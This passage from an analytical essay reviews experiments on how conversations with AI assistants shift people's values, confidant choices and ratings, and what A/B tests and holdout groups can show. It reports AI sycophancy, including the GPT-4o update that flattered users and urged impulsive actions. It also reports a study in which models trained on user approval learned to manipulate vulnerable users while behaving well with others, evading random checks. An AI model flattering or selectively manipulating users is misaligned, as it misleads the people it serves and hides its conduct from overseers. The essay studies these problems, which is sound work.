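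*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values more directly and didn't ask the AI systems to change anything. Two hundred Americans wrote advice about three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their values after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Compared with the readers, those who chatted shifted towards personal interests, especially their own advancement, and away from obligations to other people. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations.

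Because the readers also saw text from an AI system, this comparison doesn't show what people would have valued without AI. The chats also took almost four minutes longer than the reading, and the extra time may have contributed to the difference. People's advice resembled their own chat more than another participant's chat with the same model about the same dilemma, so they had clearly taken something from their own. But the questionnaire probably recorded which values the chat had brought to mind, and people can think more about their careers for ten minutes without wanting success more.

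The third trial concerns whom people want to confide in. For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to study people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose AI, and whether they would choose a human, to discuss personal issues.

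| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

This is probably the clearest evidence that ordinary use of an assistant changes what people choose. Its reference point is a month of talking to the same assistant about something else, so any effect of daily use that doesn't depend on the topic would cancel out. The analysis covers 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because many missed daily tasks or surveys. People who disliked personal chats may have been more likely to drop out. The groups also differed at the start, although the analysis adjusts for this.

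Shi and colleagues also ran shorter experiments, in which the apparent effect of talking to an AI system depends heavily on the comparison used. They asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI system or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI system chose AI for the future, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. Compared with the human chat, the AI chat seems to have shifted choices by about 25 percentage points. But the paper's counts also show what the same people chose beforehand. The share choosing AI rose from about 68 to 70 per cent in the AI group and fell from about 62 to 46 per cent in the human group. Most of the gap seems to have come from people who talked to a stranger and moved towards humans. This before-and-after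 comparison is rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently, and only a group that talked to nobody could show how much each kind of partner influenced people.

These people's preferences also may not have changed in the strict sense. After one chat, participants thought AI much better at emotional support than they had expected. They may have wanted the same thing from a confidant as before and found they could get it from AI. Or they may have come to care less about being known by another person. Both explanations fit the same choices, as with the man who learned to like black coffee.

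### Ratings

People can give higher ratings without their preferences having changed. In their preprint on sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues report experiments in which people rated flattering replies about 9 per cent higher for quality and were about 13 per cent more likely to say they would use the system again. Most people enjoy hearing that they are right, and these participants presumably did before the experiment. The higher ratings may therefore reflect an existing preference for agreement rather than a new one.

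OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it after three days. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which weakened the influence of its main reward signal. Some testers had found the model slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that good ratings in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, persuaded the company to launch it. Those tests used the previous version as the reference point and compared the two by users' short-term reactions. The episode shows that users' approval can lead a company towards flattery,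 but it doesn't show that the flattery changed what users wanted.

*Who's in Charge?* found a similar pattern in real conversations. Among the conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk that the assistant would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs-up more often than average. The rated conversations also differed in topic and in who chose to rate them, so the comparison doesn't show that the risky behaviour caused the approval.

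*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained on approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. At that rate, a random check of 50 conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of including no vulnerable users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time of the update, and 2 per cent of that is 10 million. Because Williams and Carroll used simulated users, their results are evidence about what models can learn, not about how people respond.

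Ratings can also stay the same while people's judgements change. The participants in Hong Kong rated the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. Rahman and colleagues found that participants' ratings of the AI system didn't significantly predict how far their values had shifted, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest link. A company that monitored only ratings could have missed the changes in both studies.

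People can also rate similar answers differently. In the experiments on emotional support, people enjoyed talking to an AI system more if they had asked for one. Shi and colleagues used a language model to score the replies for empathy and found no difference between the replies to people who had asked for AI and the replies to people who hadn't.

### What a higher score leaves open

Suppose a company gives an old version of its assistant to one random group and a new version to another. After a month, users of the old version rate its answers 5 out of 10 on average, and users of the new version rate its answers 7. The company then asks each group to rate the other version's answers. All scores in this example are invented.

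| | Rated by users of the old version | Rated by users of the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version's answers | 5 | 4 |
| New version's answers | 3 | 7 |

An ordinary A/B test compares only the 5 and the 7. The full table splits this 2-point gain into two parts. People who have used the old version rate the new answers 3, which is 2 points lower than they rate the old ones. But using the new version has changed how people judge its answers, which raises their score by 4 points, from 3 to 7. If users of the old version had also rated the new answers 7, the company could have attributed the whole gain to the answers themselves, whether they were more useful or just more flattering.

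The full table can show that ratings depend on which version people have used, but not whether the change was good. Each group prefers the version it has used, just as Bykvist's philosopher would prefer whichever of Oxford and Sweden he chose. A million more ratings would make the four numbers more precise but wouldn't settle which column the company should use. To choose, the company would need to know how the new version changed its users, for instance whether it taught them to spot errors or wore down their patience with criticism. Asking users whether the system is biased may not help either. Cheng and colleagues found that people called the sycophantic chatbot objective about as often as they did the critical one.

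### Asking the same people later

Some of the trials measured the same people again after a delay.

| Measure | Straight after | Later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a policy, after an AI system argued for it (Hackenburg and colleagues) | +12.9 points | +1.9 points | 5 to 10 months |
| Agreement with a policy, after a human argued for it (same trial) | +7.3 points | +0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero | 5 to 10 months |
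| AI system's lead over canvassers in donations (same trial) | 14.7 pence | 1.4 pence, not distinguishable from zero | About 4.5 months |
| Immorality ratings the chatbot tried to lower (Teng and colleagues) | −0.5 points | −0.7 points | 2 weeks |
| Immorality ratings the chatbot tried to raise (same trial) | +1.3 points | +1.5 points | 2 weeks |
| Shift towards personal values (Rahman and colleagues) | +0.31 to +0.43 points | −0.06 to +0.08 points | Until the next task |

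Most of the political persuasion wore off, though a small effect of the AI conversations remained detectable. The effect on moral judgements lasted at least two weeks. Teng and colleagues suggest that it grew stronger, but they found no significant difference between the immediate and later ratings, and only 47 people returned.

The shift in values had disappeared by the time people finished another task. It could still affect the ratings of a company that asks for a thumbs-up at the end of each chat, because users would be rating while the shift was largest. Asking the next day would avoid this. A delay also gives people time to see the results. A woman who leaves a chat convinced that she was right to snub a friend may feel differently when the friend stops calling.

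But a delayed rating reflects the user's later preferences, which the system may have shaped. Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, would still approve of the system that converted him if we asked a year later. An effect that fades isn't necessarily bad, since people also forget good advice. And a survey after ten months misses some participants. In the political trial, 2,782 of 4,055 people took part again, although the share who returned was similar in the AI and human conditions.

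### Asking people who weren't in the conversation

Cheng and colleagues measured how sycophantic AI systems are by using judges who took no part in the conversations and so couldn't have been influenced by them. They selected 2,000 posts from a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Eleven AI models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases on average. On general questions about personal advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48 per cent more often than human advisers did.

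Outside judges are most useful when a conversation affects other people or contains false claims. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict, and an outsider can notice the omission. Outside judges are less useful for deciding what the user herself should want, because they would rely on their own preferences, which she may not share. According to the preprint, its human answers probably reflect American norms. Forum users also read only one side of the story.

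Judges should also give their view of a conflict before they read the AI system's answer. Sycophantic replies made a larger difference to the judgements of people who imagined themselves in a stranger's conflict, with nothing at stake, than to those of people discussing their own lives. The two designs differ in other ways, but they give no reason to think that a reader without a stake is hard to influence.

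A company can't safely avoid the problem by using an AI judge either. *Who's in Charge?* tested a model trained to score answers by how helpful, honest and harmless they are, and found that it sometimes preferred the answer with more risk of distorting the user's judgement or actions.

### Comparing with people who went without

None of these trials had a holdout group that went without a conversation. In the 28-day study, the share of people who would choose AI for personal issues fell by 1.2 percentage points among those who discussed non-personal topics. Without a holdout group, we can't tell whether those chats had any effect.

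A holdout group could also rate an assistant's answers after a year without using it, much like the users of the old version in the invented table. Their standards would be largely independent of this assistant, but they would also lack experience of it. Before trying an AI system, many participants in the experiments on emotional support underestimated how supportive they would find it. So when a holdout group rates an assistant lower than its users do, the assistant may have distorted its users' standards, or the users may have learned something the holdout group doesn't know.
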